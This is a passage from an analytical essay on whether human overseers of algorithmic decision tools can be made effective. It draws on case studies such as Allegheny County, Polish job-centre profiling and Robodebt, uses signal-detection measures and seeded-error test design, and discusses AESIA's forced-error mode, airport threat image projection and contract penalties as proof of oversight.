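Staff investigated 66% of the cases marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those the tool had marked by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. What investigators found when they visited the families also supported these decisions. More than half of the investigated cases with scores that were too low received services, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

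This evidence comes from real decisions about children, and it counts against any claim that people can't oversee algorithms. Needing permission evidently did not stop staff from overriding the tool, although it may have discouraged some overrides. But they investigated most of the families whom the tool had wrongly marked as mandatory cases. The study also defines an error as a difference from the score the tool should have displayed, so it can't show whether staff noticed when a correctly calculated score was a bad prediction.

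De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest why the staff did well. The staff could still listen to the caller and open the original records, which held the correct data. They had time to do so and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. People hired later might lack that skill. The researchers couldn't vary these conditions, so they can't tell which mattered most.

Green mentions this study but sets it against research in which wrong algorithmic advice made experts' judgements worse. One counterexample does not overturn his wider conclusion that people generally cannot oversee algorithms reliably. However, legislators also need to know what made the exception possible, and two of the three explanations the researchers suggest concern working conditions rather than the individual overseer.

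### One override in a hundred

The Polish system, which used 24 pieces of information to sort unemployed people into three groups, shows what can happen without those conditions. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that, in early statistics, job-centre staff overrode the system's result in just under 1 in 100 cases. They rarely did so mainly because they lacked the time to consider cases in detail, but also because they feared trouble from supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision.

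Staff would rarely need to override a system that was nearly always right, so a low rate of overrides doesn't prove that oversight has failed. But there are reasons to doubt that the Polish system was that accurate. In a government evaluation, 44% of local job centres considered the profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. The national audit office found that the profiling was ineffective and could lead to discrimination. The group for people with the most serious difficulties contained about 30% of the unemployed, and job centres offered them little, so someone wrongly placed in it could miss out on help.

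Poland's Ministry of Labour wanted staff to have the final say, but also wanted more standardised decisions. In many areas, job centre staff effectively left the decision to the computer, while elsewhere they treated its result as one part of a broader assessment. The law and the software were the same everywhere, so differences in local management probably explain much of the variation. Poland decided to abolish the system by December 2019, after its Constitutional Court ruled against the way the government had introduced it.

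### How a workplace blocks a capable overseer

Experts who advise on a decision can lack the authority to change it, and more expertise would not give them that authority. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS's TechDispatch *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

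Targets can make an overseer act against her own judgement. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and sent debt notices when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but investigations found that many processed them without a proper review, partly because internal targets prioritised the number of notices over their accuracy. The EDPS considers that these employees had, in theory, the power and understanding to override the system. Training in how the software worked would have helped them little, because careful checking made them look slow.

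The interface affects what an overseer can notice. Polish advisers saw results in a form that made it hard to judge whether the results suited the person in front of them. Adding explanations can make an overseer's judgments worse. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, which the EDPS describes, wrong recommendations about antidepressants reduced accuracy when they came with brief, easily understood explanations. The Allegheny staff saw only a score, but they could check it against the original records. De-Arteaga and colleagues think showing the tool's inputs might have helped staff spot the fault, or might have discouraged them from opening those records.

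Rare errors are a different problem, because an overseer who sees hundreds of correct outputs in a row has little reason to expect a wrong one. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. Investigators blamed her distraction, but also found that Uber's design did not do enough to ensure she was paying attention. The EDPS quotes Elish's view that people are bad at jumping into an emergency at the last minute. A licensed driver who can brake for a pedestrian may still stop watching the road after hours in which the car has needed no help.

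More recent workplace reports point the same way, although the evidence is limited. In an opinion column, *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) argues that AI systems penalise the person who overrides them. She cites a news report that several contractors who graded AI answers for OpenAI had lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. McClune blames the volume of work, which is plausible, but a few dismissals don't establish the cause. The Allegheny data end in 2017 and the Joint Research Centre used simple prediction models, so neither study shows how well people oversee the language models that employers now use.

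### Three minutes for an eight-minute check

An example with invented figures shows the effect of time. A loan officer oversees a bank's credit-scoring system by reviewing the applications it refuses. After meetings and phone calls, she has 360 minutes a day for 120 refusals, which is three minutes each. A proper check takes eight minutes: two to compare the application with the data the system used, four to compare the applicant's stated income with bank statements, and two to compare the reasons for refusal with the bank's lending rules. If she overrides the system, she needs another four minutes to record why.

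Suppose six of the bank's 120 refusals are wrong, and the overseer catches 90% of the errors in cases she checks properly and never overrides a correct refusal. If she picks cases at random and checks them properly, she gets through about 44 and finds about two of the six errors. If she instead spends three minutes on every case, she won't finish comparing incomes with bank statements and will miss most of the errors that comparison would reveal, but the bank's records will show that a competent person reviewed all 120 refusals.

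| Who does the checking | Refusals checked properly | Wrong refusals found, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| One officer who catches 90% of errors | 44 | 2.0 |
| One officer who catches every error | 44 | 2.2 |
| Three officers who each catch 60% | 120 | 3.6 |
| Three officers who each catch 90% | 120 | 5.4 |
| Three officers who each catch 10% | 120 | 0.6 |

With perfect training, the single officer would find roughly one more wrong refusal a week. Adding two officers would help much more, even if all three were less skilled than she is now. This supports the sceptics' claim that the bank could spend heavily on competence and still leave most errors in place. But three officers who could hardly recognise an error would do worse than one good officer, so the bank can't solve the problem just by hiring more staff.

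The bank could also have her start with the refusals most likely to be wrong. Suppose four of the six errors fall among 40 applicants with irregular incomes, such as freelancers. If she checks those first, she finds between three and four errors a day without any extra staff. However, the bank must first find out where the errors are concentrated, which it can only do by checking a random sample of all refusals from time to time.

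### Average performance and oversight success

Researchers often judge oversight by whether people and an AI system together are more accurate than either alone. Gaube and colleagues call this synergy, citing a 2024 paper by Vaccaro and colleagues, and treat it as the most demanding form of effective oversight. Error detection, which means recognising when the system behaves inadequately and deciding whether to override it, is less demanding. A meta-analysis of synergy results averages the performance of human-AI teams over many tasks, so it does not measure whether overseers prevent harm.

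Suppose a credit tool decides 95 of 100 applications correctly. An overseer corrects three of its five errors but also reverses four correct decisions, leaving 94 correct. She lowered the accuracy, but whether her oversight failed depends on what was at stake in the seven decisions she changed. If the three people she helped would otherwise have lost their homes, and the four wrong reversals cost the bank a little money, she reduced the harm. She may have increased it if those four reversals approved loans that people could not repay.

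Someone who blindly follows a reliable tool can score well on average without catching any of its errors. To measure oversight, an employer has to count the wrong outputs the overseer stops and the correct ones she overturns, and estimate how much harm each kind of mistake does.

This also affects how much weight to give Green's evidence. Studies in which overrides reduce accuracy show that people often use their discretion badly, but they don't by themselves show that the overrides increased harm, because two errors that count equally towards accuracy can have very different consequences.

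### When nobody can check each action

Some systems act too fast for anyone to review each step. Suppose an employer uses fifty AI agents, programs that carry out a series of actions by themselves, to contact applicants, collect documents and arrange interviews. If each agent takes ten actions a minute, overseers would have to check 500 actions a minute. At five seconds per action, one person can check twelve a minute, so the employer would need 42 people checking at all times. Other agents may also act on a mistake before anyone sees it.

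No diploma or training course would make that arrangement work, so the employer would need the built-in restrictions that Gaube and colleagues suggest for such systems. For example, it could prevent the agents from rejecting anyone without a person's approval and cap how many messages they send per hour. It shouldn't rely on the agents to recognise unusual cases and pass them on. The EDPS warns that a system might not hand over control when it is uncertain, especially if nobody has built in a way for it to do so.

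Overseers can also monitor patterns instead of single outputs, which is the systemic layer of the Dagstuhl framework. Some problems are visible only in these patterns. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the choices between a man and a woman proved discrimination only when taken together. In Allegheny County, routinely comparing the tool's live inputs with the original records would probably have revealed the fault.

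Green's criticism does not directly apply to monitoring patterns. He defines human oversight as a person's judgement when an algorithm makes a particular prediction or decision, and he himself wants agencies to track overrides and check them for racial disparities. But monitoring comes too late for the people already harmed, and it doesn't remove the obstacles that front-line overseers face. An analyst who finds that the agents are ignoring older applicants still needs the authority to stop them, and a manager who has promised quick savings may not welcome the finding.

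### Writing working conditions into the role

Supporters of the task-based view can answer the sceptics by adding working conditions to the role description. For the loan officer, the bank could set a maximum of 44 refusals a day, guarantee her access to bank statements, let her approve a loan without asking her manager, and remove any bonus that depends on the number of cases closed. It could also promise not to dismiss her for overriding the system. The EDPS adds stable contracts, fair wages and healthy working hours.

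Many of these conditions are easier to check than competence. An inspector could estimate the time available per case by dividing the minutes in a shift by the number of cases in the system's log. The inspector could also compare how often managers reversed the officer's decisions to override the system with how often they reversed decisions to agree with it. Article 26(2) of the AI Act already requires overseers to have authority and support, so a regulator could ask for this evidence without a new law.

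The bank might accept the limit of 44 and leave the other 76 refusals unchecked, so the rule has to specify what happens to those cases, for example by requiring the bank to hire more officers or use the system less. The rule should also avoid a quota of overrides. Green notes that some official guidance on data protection treats constant agreement with the system as a sign that a decision is really automated. This could tempt the bank to demand a few overrides a week, which the officer could supply by approving loans at random.

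Working conditions also do little to change an overseer's aims. If the loan officer has enough time and full authority but believes her job is to protect the bank's profits, she may use both to refuse more people. She needs written guidance on which errors matter most and when fairness takes priority. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's interviews asked for this kind of guidance.

### Justifying the system before anyone uses it

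Green's alternative, which he calls institutional oversight, requires an agency to justify an algorithm before introducing it for high-stakes decisions. The agency first writes a report on whether the algorithm should have any role in the decision and how people should work with it. The public, or a body accountable to it, then reviews the report and decides whether the agency may go ahead.

The first question begins with uses that no safeguard could make acceptable, which the agency must rule out. For other uses, the answer depends on how much the decision needs individual judgement and how trustworthy the algorithm is for that purpose:

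| | Decision needs little individual judgement | Decision needs much individual judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people decide; the algorithm helps where rigorous research shows a benefit | Only people decide |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only people decide; the algorithm helps where rigorous research shows a benefit |

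Answering the second question requires experiments. Researchers would first test how ordinary people use the algorithm, because such studies are quick and can reveal basic problems. They would then test the people who do the job. The agency could adopt the algorithm only if the results suggest that it improves their decisions and that they can perform the oversight expected of them. It would also need a plan to keep monitoring both. Green assumes that oversight doesn't work unless the agency proves otherwise.

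For the review, he points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018. They must publish a report on the technology's use and effects, which the council discusses at a public meeting. State and federal agencies could follow the US procedure for new regulations, in which they publish a proposal, invite comments and explain how they have responded.

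This would make leaders answer for deciding to use a system and make it harder for them to blame its operator. Competent overseers would still have a role, because an agency could hardly prove that oversight works without testing the people who do it. But a private employer has no city council to approve its hiring tool. The nearest equivalent might be a review with workers' representatives, as the Platform Work Directive requires for evaluations of automated decisions.

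Small firms could not afford such experiments. The software company could run them for all its customers and then state in its instructions for use, which employers have to follow, how many cases an overseer can handle and what records she needs to see. But the tests would have to copy the conditions of the job, including its workload and rare errors. If loan officers catch 90% of errors when they have eight minutes per case, their bank has learned very little about how many they will catch in three minutes.

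## How an overseer's competence can be tested and proved

The task-based view only works if employers can prove competence convincingly and affordably. For the recruiter, somebody has to decide which errors she must catch, how often she must catch them, and how many test cases are needed to show that she does.

### Checklists and experiments

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe methods ranging from checklists to experiments. With a checklist, an auditor might confirm that someone has told the overseer about her tendency to trust AI outputs too much, that she has had adequate training, and that the system has a stop button. In an experiment, researchers watch overseers at work for a set time and record whether they detect wrong outputs and override them correctly.

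Checklists are cheap, but like task lists, they can become a box-ticking exercise. The recruiter's employer could tick all three items without finding out whether she can spot a bad ranking. It is also hard to know when a checklist is complete, because a drafter can always add another skill or working condition. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always argue afterwards that it chose the best available option.

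Experiments measure what overseers actually do, but they require people who can design and interpret them. Results from one workplace may not apply to another, and it is unclear whether a company should repeat the experiment after every software update or change of staff. Some requirements also have no agreed right answer to test against. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that cannot all be satisfied at once.

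Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives unclear results. But the recruiter's employer would never run the experiment, because every box would be ticked and the result would look clear. It would be safer to decide whether to run one by how much harm a missed error could do. Their workshop position paper has no data on how well either method works.

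### Catching errors without overriding too much

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that oversight depends on people reliably detecting errors, and they analyse this with signal detection theory. When an output is wrong, overriding it is a hit and accepting it is a miss. When an output is correct, overriding it is a false alarm and accepting it is a correct rejection.

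Imagine that each output makes the overseer suspicious to some degree. Wrong outputs usually look more suspicious than correct ones, but some errors look fine and some correct outputs look odd. Her sensitivity is how well she can tell the two apart. Her threshold is how suspicious she has to be before she intervenes. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, gives the usual formula for sensitivity, which psychologists write as d′ ("d-prime"):

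d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.52 and 10% becomes −1.28. Someone who overrides outputs at random has equal hit and false-alarm rates, so her d′ is zero.

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, and two overseers each review all of them.

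| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught, out of 50 | 35 (70%) | 20 (40%) |
| Wrong outputs missed | 15 | 30 |
| Correct outputs overridden, out of 950 | 95 (10%) | 19 (2%) |
| d′ | 0.52 − (−1.28) = 1.8 | −0.25 − (−2.05) = 1.8 |
| Outputs right after oversight | 890 | 951 |

Both overseers are equally good at telling wrong outputs from correct ones, but A intervenes on weaker suspicion. The last row assumes that an override always reverses the output. With no overseer, 950 outputs would be right, so B raises the total by one and A lowers it by 60. But A prevents 15 more errors than B, while making 76 more needless overrides. A is the better choice if missing an error does more than about five times as much harm as a needless override. In hiring, a needless override might take up half an hour of the employer's time with an extra interview, while a miss could mean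 that a suitable applicant doesn't get the job.

An employer therefore has to set a standard for both rates, such as catching at least 70% of wrong outputs and overriding no more than 10% of correct ones. Both A and B would pass if the employer set only a minimum d′, and someone who overrides every output would pass if it set only a minimum hit rate.

The two measures also help an employer choose a remedy. If B's employer notices only that she misses 60% of errors, it may send her on a course, although she can already tell good outputs from bad as well as A can. It would probably help more to tell her to intervene on weaker evidence, or to stop making her justify every override. If her d′ were low, intervening on weaker evidence would catch more errors but also lead to many more needless overrides, so she would need practice or a better display.

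The display can greatly affect how well a person performs. In Zhou's experiment, 18 graduate students looked for forbidden items in X-ray images of bags with the help of an automated aid. Six of them used an aid that was right 90% of the time and would have had a d′ of 2.56 on its own. When it displayed only "Danger" or "Safe", their d′ was about 11% higher than the aid's. When it could also display "Warning" or "Possible safe", the same six people averaged 1.87, which was worse than the aid alone. Six people are very few, but *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* also reports two online experiments in which the presentation of information significantly affected how well people detected errors. A test result therefore applies to a person using a particular screen, and the employer should repeat the test if the provider redesigns it.

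### How many errors a test needs

Suppose the standard is to catch 90% of errors. An overseer who catches exactly 90% in the long run could catch every error in a short test by luck. The chance of this is 0.9 raised to the power of the number of errors, which is 5.2% for 28 errors and 4.7% for 29. So if an overseer catches all 29, her employer can claim with 95% confidence that she catches at least 90% of errors like those in the test. If she misses one, the test must include 46 errors to support the same claim, or 61 if she misses two.

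Waiting for real errors would take too long. If 1% of outputs are wrong, 29 errors will turn up in about 2,900 outputs. At three minutes per CV, the recruiter would need 145 hours. Someone else would also have to check all 2,900 to find out which rankings were wrong. Seeded errors avoid both problems because the assessor decides how many there are and already knows the right answers.

In the worked example for CV screening, the recruiter passed if she found nine of ten suitable applicants among the low-ranked CVs. That test is too short to prove that she finds 90% of them. A recruiter who finds only 70% in the long run would pass about 15% of the time, and one who finds 90% would fail about 26% of the time. The test can still rule out very weak overseers, since someone who finds half would pass only about 1% of the time. Requiring 29 out of 29 would reject many good recruiters, since even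 an excellent one who catches 95% of errors would pass only 23% of the time. An employer that wants to avoid this needs a longer test that allows some misses.

The test also needs correct outputs. To show, again with 95% confidence, that the recruiter overrides no more than 5% of these, the test has to include 59 of them, and she has to leave all 59 alone. Together with the 29 errors, that makes 88 CVs, which take nearly four and a half hours to read.

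This test is probably easier than her job because a third of its outputs would be wrong. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets they missed rose from 7% to 30%. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (2019) reports that people become less willing to say a target is present when targets are rare, so their hits and false alarms both fall. An overseer could therefore behave like A during a test and like B at work. Experience does not fully protect against this effect, since *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and US airport screeners.

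The test also has to include errors in both directions. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (2026), education experts reviewed student work that came with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as either a person's or an AI's. When the score was too harsh, the experts' corrected marks were 22% further from the objective rating if the score was labelled as an AI's, but the label made no measurable difference when the score was too lenient. The recruiter's test should therefore include weak applicants whom the tool ranked high as well as good ones whom it ranked low.

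### Spain's forced-error mode

In its guide, Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA) suggests that providers build a "forced error" mode into their systems, which deliberately produces some wrong outputs so that the deployer can see whether its staff trust the system too much. The deployer would run the mode before it starts to use the system, and later for training, in a separate environment with data and cases like those in real use.

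In the guide's insulin pump example, the system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor has to notice the problem, mark the dose as wrong and enter the correct one. In another example, the system proposes an amount of welfare aid that does not fit a family's income and needs, and the official has to correct it. These tests go further than signal detection theory, under which an overseer who rejects a wrong dose scores a hit even if the dose they enter instead is also wrong.

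AESIA wants the mode to work only in test environments, since a deliberate error in live use could become a real one. This is sensible for insulin, but staff will usually know they are being tested. The recruiter will probably read more carefully during a test than on a busy working day. The provider also supplies the errors and may not want customers to discover how often people miss them. An employer can reduce this problem by adding its own cases, such as old CVs the tool is known to have misread.

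The guide doesn't specify how many errors the mode should produce or how many an overseer must catch. It asks providers for manuals that describe the mode, but a manual doesn't show that anyone has used the mode.

### False threats in airport luggage

Airports have long planted errors in live work. Screeners who examine X-ray images of bags hardly ever see a real bomb or gun, so a system called threat image projection adds a pre-recorded image of one to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Hofer and Schwaninger, in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, describe the feedback screeners get. If a screener reports the item, she gets a message that it was projected. If she doesn't report it within a set time, she gets a message that she missed a projected image. She also gets a message if she raises an alarm when nothing was projected, so she knows the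 bag may contain a real threat.

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require airports to use threat image projection, which is also used to identify officers who detect too few threats. This gives regulators a precedent for requiring employers to measure performance at work. The system can also produce a lot of data. The security research centre CASRA (2024) describes a study of 669,168 decisions on projected images, made by 1,706 screeners at one European airport over two years. That is an average of about 390 decisions per screener, or about 30 every eight weeks.

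Even with this much data, the scores can mislead. Riz à Porta and colleagues point out that some projected images look unrealistic, for instance because of visual flaws, and a screener who learns to recognise these could get a high score and still miss a real gun. The system also combines items and bags at random, so some images are much harder than others, and two screeners with the same score may have faced tests of different difficulty. Hofer and Schwaninger recommend combining many results before judging an individual. Two decades later, researchers were still examining whether the scores are reliable, in a 2025 study by Buser and colleagues listed in CASRA's list of research.

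It is also uncertain how much planted targets improve people's performance rather than just measure it. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) describes seven methods that Wolfe and colleagues tried to help people find rare targets. The only one that worked was adding short periods with many targets and feedback, but it also led to more false alarms. This suggests that people lowered their threshold for reporting a target and may not have become better at telling targets from harmless objects. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting test cases was no better at improving sensitivity than having two people read each image.

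An employer could adapt the airport method to hiring by adding an invented applicant to a real vacancy. The software would reveal the test after the recruiter decided but before anyone sent invitations, so no real applicant would be harmed. Changing a real applicant's rank instead would be riskier, because that applicant could lose an interview if the software failed to restore the rank in time. The recruiter should know that her employer uses such tests, even if she doesn't know when.

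### What an inspector can see

An inspector who visits the recruiter's employer will easily find the document that appointed her as overseer and the attendance list from her course. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that outsiders can observe only such procedures, which it calls a poor proxy for the ability to oversee a system. It cites a study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. The study gives good reason to distrust attendance lists, but it also weakens the claim that outsiders can't observe the ability itself, because the researchers measured how often the clinicians' oversight failed.

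The inspector can learn something from the system's logs, which the AI Act requires deployers to keep for at least six months. AESIA recommends recording both the system's proposal and the person's final decision. With both recorded, the inspector could calculate the recruiter's override rate, but like the figure from the VioGén audit, it would not show how often she was right. Overseer B overrode 39 of 1,000 outputs and caught 20 errors. Someone who overrode 39 at random would have the same override rate but would catch only about two errors.

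Seeded errors let the inspector tell these two people apart. He could ask how many wrong and correct outputs the test contained, how the recruiter did on each kind, who chose the cases, how much time she had and which version of the tool she used. He could also bring a sealed set of cases and watch her work through them, so that the employer couldn't choose an easy test. But Article 26(2) mentions no tests or pass marks, so an employer without test results could still point to her degree and experience.

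Inspectors would also have little to compare a result with. Laux wrote in 2023 that no general assessment of overseers' reliability was available. If a recruiter catches 70% of seeded errors, the inspector can't tell whether that is good for a recruiter. Authorities could gradually collect results for comparison by asking employers to report how their overseers do on the same test cases.

### Contract penalties as a substitute for proof

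A client that can't test another company's overseers might instead ask for a financial promise. Suppose a hospital buys scan readings from a company that uses AI and says its radiologists check every result. The company could promise to pay a fixed sum if a reading is proved wrong. This promise would be more expensive for a company with poor overseers, so willingness to make it could show clients which companies have good ones. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Andreas Bauer, September 2026) presents a mathematical model of how large these promises can be. It covers penalties that companies agree in contracts, but not fines from regulators.

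In the model, the promised sum has to be large enough to compensate the client on average, even though some failures can't be proved. If the client can prove half of them, the company must promise twice the value at stake. The smallest multiple that works is

1 ÷ [p × (1 − s)]

where p is the basic chance of proving a failure and s reflects how far the checks fail together with the AI because both rely on the same underlying model. For a software project with p = 0.85 and s = 0.4, the multiple is 1.96. The company must also be able to pay the sum, and the courts must be willing to enforce it.

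Since a 2015 Supreme Court decision, English courts have enforced an agreed penalty unless it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the party it protects. Bauer assumes that courts could accept preserving human oversight as such an interest, but only if penalties as large as companies expect courts to enforce would distinguish good providers from bad ones. This makes expectations self-fulfilling. In his figures for England, if companies expect courts to enforce penalties above 1.77 times the loss, the expected level rises over time to four times the loss. If they expect less, it falls to simple compensation, and clients then learn nothing from the promises.

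Insurance can move the market from one outcome to the other. If insurers withdraw cover and providers can pay only 1.5 times the value at stake, expectations fall below 1.77 within three model periods. In the model's basic version, restoring cover later does not bring back the larger penalties.

The legal assumption is the weakest part of the argument. Bauer knows of no court that has recognised preserving human oversight as a legitimate interest, and he accepts that a single ruling against this assumption could refute the model for the country concerned. The figures are also uncertain. He took the multiple of four from a dispute about a default interest rate, and under his alternative assumptions the tipping point ranges from 1.62 to 2.20. A proof-checking program verified some of the mathematics, but it can't establish how judges will behave. Bauer also discloses that he runs a compliance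 advisory firm.

The model would probably not work for hiring. Its figures assume that a client has a baseline chance of 78% to 85% of proving a failure, in areas such as audits and remote scan readings. A rejected applicant rarely finds out that a tool misranked her. If only one failure in ten could be proved, a provider would have to promise to pay ten times the loss, far more than English courts would enforce under the model's assumptions. The recruiter also works for the company that uses the tool, so no contract with an outside provider covers how well she does her job.

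Even where the model applies, companies could avoid the problem by writing the promise as a price adjustment, which the English rule on penalties does not cover. Bauer calculates that the harm from restrictive courts could then be at most the cost of drafting such a contract. Clients could also ask for the results of seeded tests and so depend less on the promise, but it would still give the provider a reason to keep its overseers' skills up between tests.

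### The cost for a small employer

Checking a diploma might take one email to a university, whereas the 88-CV test would take the recruiter nearly four and a half hours. If two colleagues first had to read every CV separately to agree on the right answers, that would add almost nine hours. The total would be about thirteen hours, not counting the time needed to write the planted CVs.

In the worked example, the tool saves the recruiter thirteen hours per vacancy, because she spends two hours reading 40 CVs instead of fifteen hours reading all 300. The test takes about as much time as the tool saves on one vacancy of that size. An employer that fills ten such vacancies a year has time for the test, but one that fills a single vacancy a year would spend about as long on the test and the 40 CVs as on reading all 300.

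A recruiter's diploma is cheap to check because she and her university have already paid for her education. But requiring one could be expensive for a small employer whose only recruiter doesn't have it, since the employer would have to hire someone else or give up the AI tool.

AESIA's guide notes that the AI Act lets small companies submit technical documentation in a simplified form, but this mainly helps small providers. To prove that its only recruiter catches 90% of seeded errors, a small company still needs as many of those errors as a bank needs for each of its loan officers. Langer and colleagues warn that uncertainty about what counts as compliance burdens small businesses without a compliance department most, and may discourage them from using AI at all.

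As with the experiments that Green proposes, the provider could prepare one set of cases for many customers. If it spent 200 hours preparing a good set for 500 customers, that would be 24 minutes per customer, though the recruiter would still spend her four and a half hours on the test. The provider would have to replace the cases regularly because the answers would get out. An outside certifier could choose the cases so that the provider did not set the difficulty of its own test.

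A small employer could also plant one invented applicant in each real vacancy, but at ten vacancies a year it would take almost three years to reach 29, and the tool would probably have changed by then. It could instead use a short test and claim less. If the recruiter catches ten out of ten seeded errors, her employer can say with 95% confidence that she catches at least 74% of such errors. That may be enough for a tool that shortlists applicants for a shop job, but a hospital would need stronger proof before it let someone oversee a tool that looks for bleeding in the brain.
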